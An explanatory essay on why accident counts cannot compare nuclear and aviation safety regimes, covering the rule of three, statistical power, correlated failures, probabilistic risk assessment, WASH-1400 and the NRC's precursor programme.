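# Evaluating nuclear and aviation safety regimes with few operators and rare accidents

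## Why accident counts cannot compare safety regimes

A safety regime consists of the rules, regulator, inspections, penalties and industry self-monitoring bodies that govern one hazardous activity in one jurisdiction. Nuclear power and airliner manufacturing have some of the most elaborate regimes. The economist François Lévêque studied the American, French and Japanese nuclear regimes in *Safety regulation* (2014), which follows the regulator's work from the licence and reactor design through construction and operation to the plant's final closure. Governments would like to know which regime works better, but they cannot find out by counting accidents, because severe accidents are rare and only a few companies could have them. Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they write rules for frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

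### Two reactor fleets and two aircraft makers

An operator is the company that runs a hazardous installation or aircraft and is responsible for its safety. The United States has many nuclear operators under one regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In early 2025 the NRC counted 94 reactors at 54 sites, with 21 parent companies and about 80 designs. Palisades in Michigan has since become the 95th reactor under its oversight, though it had not restarted by March 2026. In its ratings for 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of the 95 reactors in the highest of five performance categories and the other five in the second. The American regime also includes a private industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which helped prepare the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's account of its nuclear safety to other governments.

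Électricité de France (EDF) runs every power reactor in France. There are 56 older units, which the national audit court examined, according to Batinfo's *Report of the Court of Auditors*, and a new one at Flamanville. Two older bodies merged in January 2025 to form the regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). The French reactors closely resemble one another, whereas the NRC regards each American reactor as unique.

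Aviation is even more concentrated in manufacturing, where Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the certification of Boeing's designs, partly through Boeing's own employees, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leads the certification of Airbus's. Each agency relies heavily on the other's findings when it approves a foreign aircraft.

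### What no accidents can prove

The reactor accident of most concern is core damage, in which cooling fails and the fuel overheats and begins to melt. Three barriers normally contain the radioactive material: the metal tubes around the fuel, the closed circuit of cooling water, and the containment building (ASNR, *Les centrales nucléaires d’EDF*, 2026). Core damage breaches the tubes, so preventing a release then depends on the other two barriers.

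An accident count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened. Airlines measure exposure in flights, and nuclear engineers measure it in reactor-years. One reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025) reports that the world had accumulated about 20,200 reactor-years at 653 reactors by the end of 2024.

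That experience contains very few core melts. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives 3 to 5 core damage events in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years accumulated by then. The count is 3 if Fukushima in 2011 is treated as one accident, alongside Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and 5 if its three melted cores are counted separately. Even 3 is more than the single event expected at 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the rate the paper takes as the most conservative estimate from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). PRA calculates accident frequency from the chances that components, people and barriers fail.

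The excess over 1 in 10,000 is weak evidence because it could be due to chance. Every power reactor ever built, taken together, has given us three accidents in 20,200 reactor-years, an average rate of about 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 2,300, a factor of 14, and includes 1 in 10,000.

Most single regimes provide less data, because they have had no severe accident. Statisticians handle this case with the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published in 1983 for medical use. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). Setting that chance to 5% gives λN = 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues argued in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that surgeons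 needed reminding of this rule, because some were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations based on their own series of patients.

*Measuring Safety under Varying Transparency* (Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque, 2016) analysed 1,042 reactor-years of EDF's operations in France between 1997 and 2014, during which no core melted. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the meltdown rate is therefore one per 347 reactor-years. At that rate, France's 57 reactors would have a meltdown every six years on average, so nearly two decades without one does not rule out a very unsafe regime.

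If a new aircraft completes 100,000 flights without a fatal crash, the upper 95% confidence limit on its fatal crash rate is still about 1 in 33,000 flights. Regulators would ground any modern jet that crashed that often.

Comparing regimes by their upper limits is a mistake because, as long as the count is zero, the limit depends only on exposure. A fleet with ten times the reactor-years gets a limit ten times lower, whether or not it is run better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can become incoherent, because a decision-maker may end up comparing a pessimistic bound for one option with an ordinary estimate for another. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian remedy, which is to express everything already known about the risk as a probability distribution (the prior) and then update it with the data.

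That advice is sound for a single decision, but it does little to help compare regimes. Suppose an analyst begins with an estimate of 1 in 10,000, held as firmly as if one accident had occurred in 10,000 reactor-years. The 1,042 French reactor-years move the estimate only to 1 in 11,042, so the result depends almost entirely on the initial estimate.

### Seventy core melts

Comparing two regimes' accident rates takes far more data than bounding the rate of one. Suppose one fleet has a true core damage rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years and another has 2 in 10,000, a large difference that any government would want to know about. Both fleets have the same exposure, and the analyst uses a two-sided test with the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting one that does.

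If the safer fleet has a accidents, the other should have about 2a. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is the square root of 1/a + 1/(2a). For the test to work as specified, the logarithm of the true ratio must be 2.80 standard errors away from zero, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% test and 0.84 for the 80% power:

ln 2 = 2.80 × √(1/a + 1/(2a))

This gives a = 24.5, so the comparison needs about 25 accidents in one fleet and 49 in the other. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the safer fleet would need about 245,000 reactor-years to have 25 accidents, and the other fleet would need to run for as many reactor-years. Other textbook approximations give slightly lower figures, around 230,000. The United States, with 95 reactors, would take about 2,600 years to accumulate 245,000 reactor-years, and France, with 57, would take about 4,300. The whole comparison would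 require 24 times the reactor-years that the world has logged since the industry began, and more than 70 core melts.

Larger differences in accident rates take less time to detect, but still a long time. If one fleet had a core melt every 10,000 reactor-years on average and the other every 1,000, an exact version of the test would need somewhat over 10,000 reactor-years from each fleet. That is more than a century of American operation and nearly two centuries of French operation. Accident counts can therefore reveal a very dangerous regime, but only after several core melts.

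The accident record gives little basis for comparing the United States and France. Of the three accidents in the lower count, one happened in the United States and none in France. If both fleets were equally safe, a single accident among their 152 present-day reactors would have a 62% chance of happening in the United States, because it has more reactors.

Another drawback of waiting for more accident data is that regimes change in the meantime, so an average over thousands of years would not describe any regime that existed. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) found that nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million have become less frequent per operating reactor since the 1970s. France reorganised its regulator in 2025.

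Researchers therefore count proxies, which are more frequent events, such as shutdowns or rule violations, that stand in for rare accidents. This greatly increases statistical power. The table below applies the same calculation, detecting a doubling of the rate with 80% power, to three kinds of event. The middle row uses the estimate by Wheatley and colleagues of about one accident a year worldwide costing more than $20 million, spread over the 417 reactors now in operation. The last row uses the French average of 1.14 automatic shutdowns per reactor-year that Bizet and colleagues report. An automatic shutdown is an unplanned stop that a reactor's protection system triggers.

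| Event | Rate in the safer fleet | Reactor-years needed per fleet | Time for 95 US reactors | Time for 57 French reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 245,000 | 2,600 years | 4,300 years |
| Accident above $20 million | about 1 in 400 reactor-years | about 10,000 | about 105 years | about 175 years |
| Automatic shutdown | 1.14 per reactor-year | about 22 | under 3 months | under 5 months |

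The shutdown figures are slightly optimistic, because the number of shutdowns varies more between French reactors than the formula assumes. Even so, comparing regimes by shutdowns takes months, while comparing them by accidents would take millennia. But the shutdown comparison answers a different question. An automatic shutdown usually means the protection system worked as intended, and a regime could halve the number of shutdowns without making a meltdown any less likely.

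Some proxies, such as precursors, are closer to the accident itself. A precursor is an event or fault that removes some of the defences against a severe accident without causing one. For example, a fire that burns through control cables and disables core cooling is a precursor if the operators restore cooling in time. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* lists such fires among many lesser nuclear incidents, and argues that sound statistics on the worst accidents require studying the smaller ones as well.

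Accident counts can mislead because a single accident can cause most of the damage. Wheatley and colleagues gathered 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and found that Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of their total cost. A regime that halved the number of small accidents but didn't change the chance of the largest would look twice as safe by count, even though most of the expected damage would remain.

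### When fifty-seven reactors count as nine

With 245,000 reactor-years from each country, the difference between the two rates would be clear, but the reason for it would not, because there are so few operators. The calculation above treats every reactor as having the same, independent chance of an accident. But reactors share owners, designs, suppliers and training, so a problem at one may soon occur at another.

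ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, writes that a standardised fleet gives EDF and its overseers deep experience of one technology. It also writes that a generic defect (a flaw in design, manufacture or maintenance that many installations share) could affect every reactor in the country. Aircraft makers face the same hazard. Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, involved the same flight-control software, and every aircraft of the type carried it.

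An accident count carries less information when reactors share faults. If n units all share a correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent units. Nobody has measured ρ for core damage, so I use 0.1 only as an illustration. At that value, the 57 French reactors carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The 94 American reactors that the NRC counted in early 2025 belong to 21 parent companies. If those companies are of equal size and reactors share faults only within a company, the 94 are equivalent to about 70 independent reactors. The real American figure must be lower, because the companies buy from the same vendors and reactors of similar age tend to develop similar problems at the same time. According to IAEA's *Age Distribution* (2026), 97 of the world's 417 operating reactors were between 39 and 42 years old in July 2026.

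Fukushima shows the effect in the accident record. A single tsunami led to three core meltdowns at one plant run by one operator. Counting them as three observations raises the world total from three to five and makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because all three meltdowns came from the same failure to protect the site.

Regulators are not independent of one another. They exchange staff, methods and findings, review each other's reports, and tend to adopt similar requirements after a major accident. ASNR (2026) describes a growing demand to harmonise the approval of small reactors across countries and says that it promotes cooperation between safety authorities. This may well be good for safety, but it undermines comparisons, because when regulators adopt each other's best rules, the gap between regimes shrinks even if the rules work.

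National data from France also cannot separate the effects of regulator, operator and design, because the country has only one combination of the three. If French reactors turned out to be safer than American ones, the cause might be ASNR, EDF, the reactor type or the terrain, and more reactor-years would only measure the combined effect more precisely. The United States is more useful to study because its reactors have different owners under the same regulator, but comparing them can reveal the effect of ownership more easily than the effect of the NRC.

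### Three questions for any substitute

Because accident counts cannot show which regime is safer, a comparison depends on whether the other things researchers count or judge reflect safety or only reporting. A rise in reported events may mean that a plant has become more dangerous. It may also be a reporting effect, meaning that staff have become better at noticing faults and more willing to admit them.

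EDF and the French nuclear regulator, ASNR, recently disagreed over such a number. Cattenom, a four-reactor EDF plant in north-eastern France, reported 37 significant safety events in 2022, 50 in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to ASNR's *Bilan 2025 et programme 2026* (2026). In a presentation on the plant's 2025 maintenance outages, EDF cited the number of reports as proof that the site is good at detecting anomalies. In *Campagne d’arrêts 2025* (2025), ASNR calls the number of events during the last three outages particularly high, notes a strong human and organisational element in them, and asks for an analysis of the whole situation. The totals are consistent with both readings, and the more serious events among them, those at level 1 of the seven-level international scale, stayed at two or three a year, too few to decide between the two.

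One solution is to count only perfectly detected events, which nobody can miss or hide. The usual example is an automatic reactor shutdown. Bizet and colleagues chose these shutdowns and the unplanned use of emergency systems for this reason. However, such events may have little to do with the disaster in question.

An accident count for one regime cannot show whether the regime improved safety. Researchers also need an estimate of what would have happened without it. They may follow the same reactors before and after a rule change, compare plants that changed owner with plants that did not, or compare countries. Each method leaves other possible explanations for any difference. Before-and-after comparisons include the effects of whatever else changed in those years, and comparisons between France and other countries cannot easily separate the effect of the French regulator from the effects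 of the operator and reactor design.

A fair test of whether a safety measure predicts accidents uses readings from before the accident, because investigators who know the outcome can nearly always find a sign that someone should have heeded. The test also has to include plants that showed the same sign and had no accident. Even then, one accident may be weak evidence. With 90 of 95 American reactors in the top category, about 95% of accidents would happen at top-rated reactors even if the rating carried no information. A meltdown at one of the other five would be much stronger evidence, and it would favour the rating.

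## Calculating the risk of a reactor core melt

Core melts are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them, so they calculate it using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). PRA relies on data about smaller failures, such as a pump that doesn't start, which happen often enough to measure. The result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that damage the core per reactor-year. If these frequencies were reliable, a government could use them to compare two safety regimes without waiting for seventy core melts to provide enough data.

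### From one leak to a core damage frequency

An event tree begins with an initiating event and branches at every system or human action that could stop the accident. Suppose a small leak opens in a reactor's cooling circuit once in 100 reactor-years (the numbers here are illustrative). Emergency pumps should then force water in at high pressure, but they fail 1 time in 1,000. If they fail, the operators can still lower the pressure so that other pumps can take over, but they fail to do this 1 time in 10. If the emergency pumps work, the tank supplying them eventually runs low, and the operators must switch them to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building. The operators fail to make the switch 1 time in 1,000.

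| Path after the leak | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps work, operators switch the supply | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.999 | 0.00998 | Core safe |
| Pumps work, operators fail to switch | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.001 | 0.00001 | Core damage |
| Pumps fail, operators lower the pressure | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.000009 | Core safe |
| Pumps fail, operators fail to lower the pressure | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.000001 | Core damage |

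The two damaging paths add up to 0.000011 core melts per reactor-year, or about 1 in 91,000 reactor-years. The last branch is whether the containment building holds. If it fails in 1 melt out of 20, leaks of this kind cause a large release about once in 1.8 million reactor-years. A full PRA repeats the calculation for every initiating event the analysts can think of, such as larger leaks, power cuts, fires and earthquakes. The reactor's core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the damaging paths in all the trees.

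Analysts usually calculate the chance that a whole system fails by using a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the component faults that could produce it. Suppose the emergency system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as the same maintenance mistake, they fail together about 1 time in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and in this example the analyst's guess about how often it occurs changes the result by a factor of ten.

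Human error matters even more in this example, because the failure to switch the water supply accounts for about nine-tenths of the core damage frequency. If operators fail 1 time in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total rises from 1 in 91,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised PRAs for assuming that plant workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

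### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

Early regulators worked without such calculations. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked designers to show that a reactor could withstand the "maximum credible accident". Goumri's *Making the accident hypothetical* recounts that experts generally called an accident credible if a single equipment failure or mistake could cause it. Some suggested ignoring any accident that needed more than three or four independent faults. Clifford Beck, who led the commission's staff work on these criteria, admitted in 1959 that nobody could define a credible accident objectively.

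Early attempts to estimate the probability of reactor accidents went badly. According to *WASH-1400*, a short history Bartel (2016) wrote for the NRC, a contractor estimated in the mid-1960s that the chance of a catastrophic accident was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The Atomic Energy Commission did not believe the estimate and blamed the error on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

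In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger effort. He warned that the results might be quite inaccurate. Sixty people worked on the project over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

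Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and calculated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. By then, American reactors of these types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above one melt in 67 reactor-years, so the team was claiming that the reactors were about 300 times safer than experience could demonstrate. The team also expected most melts to do little harm to the public. The executive summary compared the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people with the chance that a meteor would do so.

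Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired hearings on the study, complained that it gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC responded by appointing seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

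Some of the faults the reviewers listed made reactors look too safe. The data on component failures were thin, and the team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures. Other faults made reactors look too dangerous, because the team had borrowed cautious assumptions from regulators and given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both kinds of fault. It burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, but the operators shut the reactor down safely with emergency repairs. The reviewers were not convinced by the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the total risk.

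One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by operating experience. A government would need to show this to compare two regimes that had never had a melt.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate. The commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, according to its policy statement as quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* set the Lewis committee's review beside earlier ones by the electricity industry's research institute. It disputed the view that the direction of the error was unknowable, arguing that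 the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small.

### Three Mile Island as a test

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps in the plant's secondary cooling system had failed, and the backup pumps did not deliver water either. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that the core needed.

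WASH-1400 had identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Rasmussen's team was also right that containment would greatly limit the release from such an accident.

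However, the team had not identified the actual sequence, in which operators switched off the pumps because they misread an instrument. A PRA of one reactor could not represent the whole fleet. Bartel points out that Surry was a Westinghouse reactor, while the one at Three Mile Island was a Babcock & Wilcox design with different steam generators.

The accident is also a rough test of the total. The team reported 200 reactor-years of operation and about 50 plants in 1975, so American reactors had probably accumulated around 400 reactor-years by March 1979. At the team's estimate of 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 2%, and at the pessimistic end of its range, the chance was about 10%. If the true rate was 12 times lower than the estimate, the chance was under 0.2%. One accident is not enough to establish the rate, but this one is hard to reconcile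 with the claim that the estimate was far too pessimistic.

Three Mile Island revived interest in PRA, and the Lewis review led the NRC to start a programme to analyse precursors. A 1990 NRC study of five plants drew on 15 more years of data than WASH-1400. Its results were similar, though it estimated that the plants were somewhat safer.

### Calculated and observed rates after Fukushima

Fukushima reopened the argument over whether calculated frequencies were too low. Power reactors worldwide have had about 1.5 core melt accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, three times the WASH-1400 figure. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, report that Japanese operators now calculate core damage frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If every power reactor in history had run at 1 in 100,000, the chance of three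 or more accidents in 20,200 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 850. The Japanese figures could still be right, because they describe present-day plants operating under stricter rules, while the historical record includes Chernobyl, a very different design, and reactors that later gained better equipment and training.

In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014), Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque asked how much a single accident should change the estimated risk of a core melt. The simplest Poisson model treats accidents as independent and gives a reactor-year in 1975 the same weight as one in 2010. They argued that accidents are not independent, and used a model in which the accident rate can change over time and recent years count for more. In that model, Fukushima increased the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the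 world in the following year by a factor of ten.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much Fukushima's effect on the estimated risk depends on the weight given to past data. With equal weights, Fukushima raises the count from two accidents to three, and the estimated rate rises by about half. If past data instead lose 10% of their weight every year and the number of reactors stays constant, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl together count as 0.12 of an accident by the end of 2010. A year later, with Fukushima included, the total is 1.11, about nine times as high. If the data lose 5% a year, the estimate rises threefold, and if they lose 20%, it rises about 175-fold.

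Counting Fukushima's three melted cores separately also changes the result, from a ninefold increase to a 26-fold one. These figures measure how much each method's estimate changes with new evidence. They don't mean that the world's reactors became more dangerous on the day of the tsunami. Two analysts using the same accident list can disagree by a factor of a hundred.

Wheatley and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on a few disasters by using many more events. Their database covers the whole nuclear energy industry, including mines and fuel transport, and includes any accident that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. Their statistics use only the events that cost more than $20 million, of which 44 happened before 1980 and 59 after. The median cost fell from $283 million in the earlier period to $77 million in the later one, but very costly accidents became a larger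 share of the total. After 1980, the chance that an accident exceeds a given cost is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.55 power of that cost, so accidents exceeding ten times a given cost are still about 28% as frequent as those exceeding it.

From the accident rate and this cost distribution, they calculated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. When they published the work in *Risk Analysis* in 2017, their estimate for Fukushima had lengthened to 60 to 150 years, up to three times the earlier figure.

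Some nuclear experts object to pooling accidents because every reactor is different and the industry changes after each accident. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control room simulators and new emergency instructions, and Fukushima led to designs that can cool the core for longer without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers make usable estimates for companies even though those companies also learn from their losses. They also found that the accident rate fell sharply around the time of Chernobyl but has shown no significant decline since. These are reasonable grounds for pooling recent accidents to estimate their frequency.

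The case for extrapolating from minor accidents to disasters is weaker. It assumes that both follow the same pattern, but its proponents found that the largest radiation releases do not fit the pattern of smaller ones. A costly accident at a mine or an enrichment plant is also poor evidence of how a reactor core might melt. Raw incident counts are even harder to interpret, because they reflect the growth of the reactor fleet and perhaps changes in reporting, as well as changes in safety. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* gives 0.55 incidents a year in the industry's early decades, 3.6 between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and slightly above 2 since.

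A world average is also a poor guide to the risk under a particular regime. Accident rates differed by as much as a factor of three between the regions that Wheatley and colleagues compared, although some of the difference could come from uneven reporting, because they relied partly on English-language newspaper articles.

### Comparing regimes by their calculated risk

PRA specialists say the method is sound and attribute the gap between calculation and experience to the hazards that most assessments leave out. These assessments often cover only equipment failures inside the plant during normal operation. WASH-1400 considered reactors only at full power. Later studies added shutdown periods, fires, earthquakes and floods.

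If this defence is right, it rules out most simple comparisons between countries. Suppose one country's operators report a core melt risk of 1 in 100,000 for internal failures at full power, and another's report 1 in 50,000 for internal failures, fires, earthquakes and shutdown periods together. The second fleet could easily be safer, because leaving hazards out of an assessment lowers the calculated risk.

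Fukushima showed that a hazard omitted from a risk calculation can be a large one. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and the tsunami then disabled the emergency supply, so one natural event defeated several defences. Zheng and colleagues argue that Japan's reluctance to make probabilistic risk assessment part of its binding rules had left plants relying on assumptions that didn't cover such rare external hazards, though they consider a weak safety culture the root cause.

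Numerical safety goals, which state how small the calculated risk should be, also differ. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on such goals after Three Mile Island and, by its own account, released a first proposal for comment in February 1982. The final policy followed in 1986. The usual international target for existing reactors is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000, whether or not any radioactivity escapes. The British limits that Zheng and colleagues give as an example apply instead to accidents with a large release. In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the commission's advisory committee stresses that the American goals apply to the average across plants, not to individual plants. A regime could therefore meet its goal even if a few of its plants exceeded the target risk.

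Operators also have an interest in the result, and they usually carry out the assessment themselves. Zheng and colleagues write that regulators tend to add cautious assumptions, while operators may favour optimistic ones. In Japan the regulator mostly makes general comments on operators' PRAs and does not check them rigorously. Zheng and colleagues fear that a strict goal of 1 in a million would make the problem worse, since engineers might adjust the model, perhaps without realising it, until the plant passed.

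The paper also warns against setting an easy goal. Japanese plants already report core melt risks 10 to 100 times lower than 1 in 10,000, so that goal would give operators no reason to improve and might even convince them that meeting the number was enough. The paper compares this to Japan's pre-Fukushima "safety myth", the belief that a plant that complied with the rules was completely safe.

They propose a fixed upper limit on the risk to the public and a target for each plant that must be lower than that plant's current estimated risk. Operators would revise the target every ten years and commit to physical improvements. France already reviews its reactors every ten years against the standards for newer designs, and British operators must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

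The argument about complacency is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The safety myth grew up around engineering rules, and Zheng and colleagues do not compare operators that have easy numerical goals with those that have demanding ones. Under their remedy, an operator's target would depend on its present risk estimate, so it might prefer to start with a high one, because some of the later "improvement" could then come from revising the model. A regulator would have to check the PRAs independently, and Zheng and colleagues say Japan lacks the capacity to do that.

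### Finding weak points

The strongest defence of PRA is that it shows how accidents could happen, which is useful even if the estimate of total risk is unreliable. Lewis and colleagues recommended mapping the possible accident sequences even where the data were too poor to put reliable numbers on them. WASH-1400 had already drawn attention to small leaks and to station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, and the NRC adopted a rule on blackouts in 1988. WASH-1400 also suggested that large pipe ruptures, which had dominated reactor design, mattered less than people had thought. Saul Levine, its staff director, used the study to identify regulations that were too strict and others that were inadequate.

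*Managing Safety-Related Disruptions* offers evidence that conducting a PRA makes plants run more safely. It covers 101 American reactors from 1985 to 1998, using more than 25,000 monthly event reports. In Generic Letter 88-20, the NRC required every operator to conduct a PRA. After operators submitted their assessments, the monthly number of safety-related disruptions was 8% to 27% lower. The rate of recurring events was 42% lower, possibly because the work helped operators learn from earlier faults.

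The statistical model gives each reactor its own baseline, so lasting differences between good and bad plants can't produce the result. It also includes time trends to allow for gradual improvement. Because the NRC required a PRA from every operator, the finding doesn't rest only on those that would have volunteered.

But because every operator had to submit a PRA, no group of reactors went without one throughout, so the estimate depends on when each operator submitted. Operators whose plants were already improving may have finished sooner. The NRC and the industry were also pushing for better maintenance in the same years, and controlling for a smooth trend would not fully account for improvements that came in steps. PRA may also have changed which faults operators thought worth reporting. On the other hand, the measured effect may be too small, because engineers learn about a plant while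 they build the model, and some of the benefit probably came before submission.

If PRA caused the improvement, operators that had completed one before the NRC's letter should already have had much of the benefit, but their plants kept improving between 1990 and 1995. The paper suggests that revisiting or repeating a PRA can bring further gains. The same pattern would also appear if something else was improving the whole industry.

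A more convincing test would check whether disruptions began to fall before the PRA work started, and whether automatic shutdowns, which operators can't hide, fell by a similar amount. The published result is good evidence that disruptions declined as PRA spread, but weaker evidence that PRA caused the whole decline. It provides little direct evidence about core melts, and neither would a count of automatic shutdowns.

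## Precursors and inspection findings at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, started after the Lewis review of 1978, the NRC uses the plant models behind a PRA to estimate how close each fault or upset came to damaging a reactor core. The agency separately rates every reactor through its Reactor Oversight Process, using inspections and operator-reported data. NRC staff used results from both programmes to argue for a 38% cut in routine inspection hours, which the commissioners approved in March 2026.

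### From an event report to a probability

American operators must report certain faults and upsets to the NRC. Its staff screen out reports of problems that clearly pose little risk and analyse most of the rest with a computer model of the plant. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, if something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of off-site power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant in the meantime, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If inspectors have already rated the risk of a fault, analysts normally use that rating.

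Suppose a storm cuts off-site power to a reactor while one of its two emergency diesel generators is out of service (the numbers here are illustrative). The second generator fails with a chance of 0.03. A steam-driven pump can then cool the core without mains power, but it fails with a chance of 0.05. If it does, the core is damaged unless workers restore power in time, and they fail to do so with a chance of 0.1. The conditional core damage probability is

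0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,700. With both generators available and failing independently, it would have been 33 times lower.

Now suppose the generator is broken but no storm comes. If the plant loses off-site power once in 50 years on average, the fault adds about 3 in a million to the chance of core damage for each year it lasts. The added risk would reach the programme's threshold of 1 in a million after about four months. A fault's score therefore depends on how long it goes unnoticed as well as on what is broken.

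The programme and the inspectors use the same scale of risk:

| Chance of core damage, or increase in it | Colour of an inspection finding | Precursor programme |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Green | Not a precursor |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | White | Precursor |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | Precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Red | Important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Red | Significant precursor |

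An event that disturbs the plant must score at least 1 in a million, or as high as a lasting loss of normal cooling (the feedwater and condenser) would at the same plant, whichever is higher. This rule keeps routine shutdowns off the list, but it can also exclude an event that scores higher than one counted at another plant. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at Waterford in Louisiana, the reactor shut down automatically, and one set of safety equipment had to run on its diesel generator. Analysts scored the event at 6 in a million, but Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so it did not count. In July a loss of off-site power at South Texas scored 4 in a million and did count.

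Both cases appear in Hunter (2025), *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Staff screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding for which the operator had filed no event report. Six of the ten involved faults affecting emergency diesel generators. Two of these were the same fault at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, counted once for each of the plant's two reactors.

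The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. A Federal Register notice (2026) published the same day stated that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". Significant precursors contribute to the list of abnormal occurrences prepared for Congress.

Hunter counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. The yearly rate showed no statistically significant trend over the decade. He took the lack of a significant increase as a sign that operators were managing risk well and that the NRC's oversight remained effective.

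So few events give that reading only weak support. If precursors occur independently at about seven a year, the rate would have to almost triple over the decade for the usual test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Precursors involving diesel generator failures do look worse. Hunter found 16 in the last three years, equal to the highest three-year count on record, although their ten-year trend was not statistically significant either.

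### Why the scores do not add up to an accident rate

When an event disturbs a plant, analysts score it after learning how the plant responded. They treat equipment that failed as certain to fail, but give equipment that worked its usual chance of failure. Adding up a year's scores therefore does not give the expected number of core melts. For these events, it would if analysts scored each one before learning how the plant responded.

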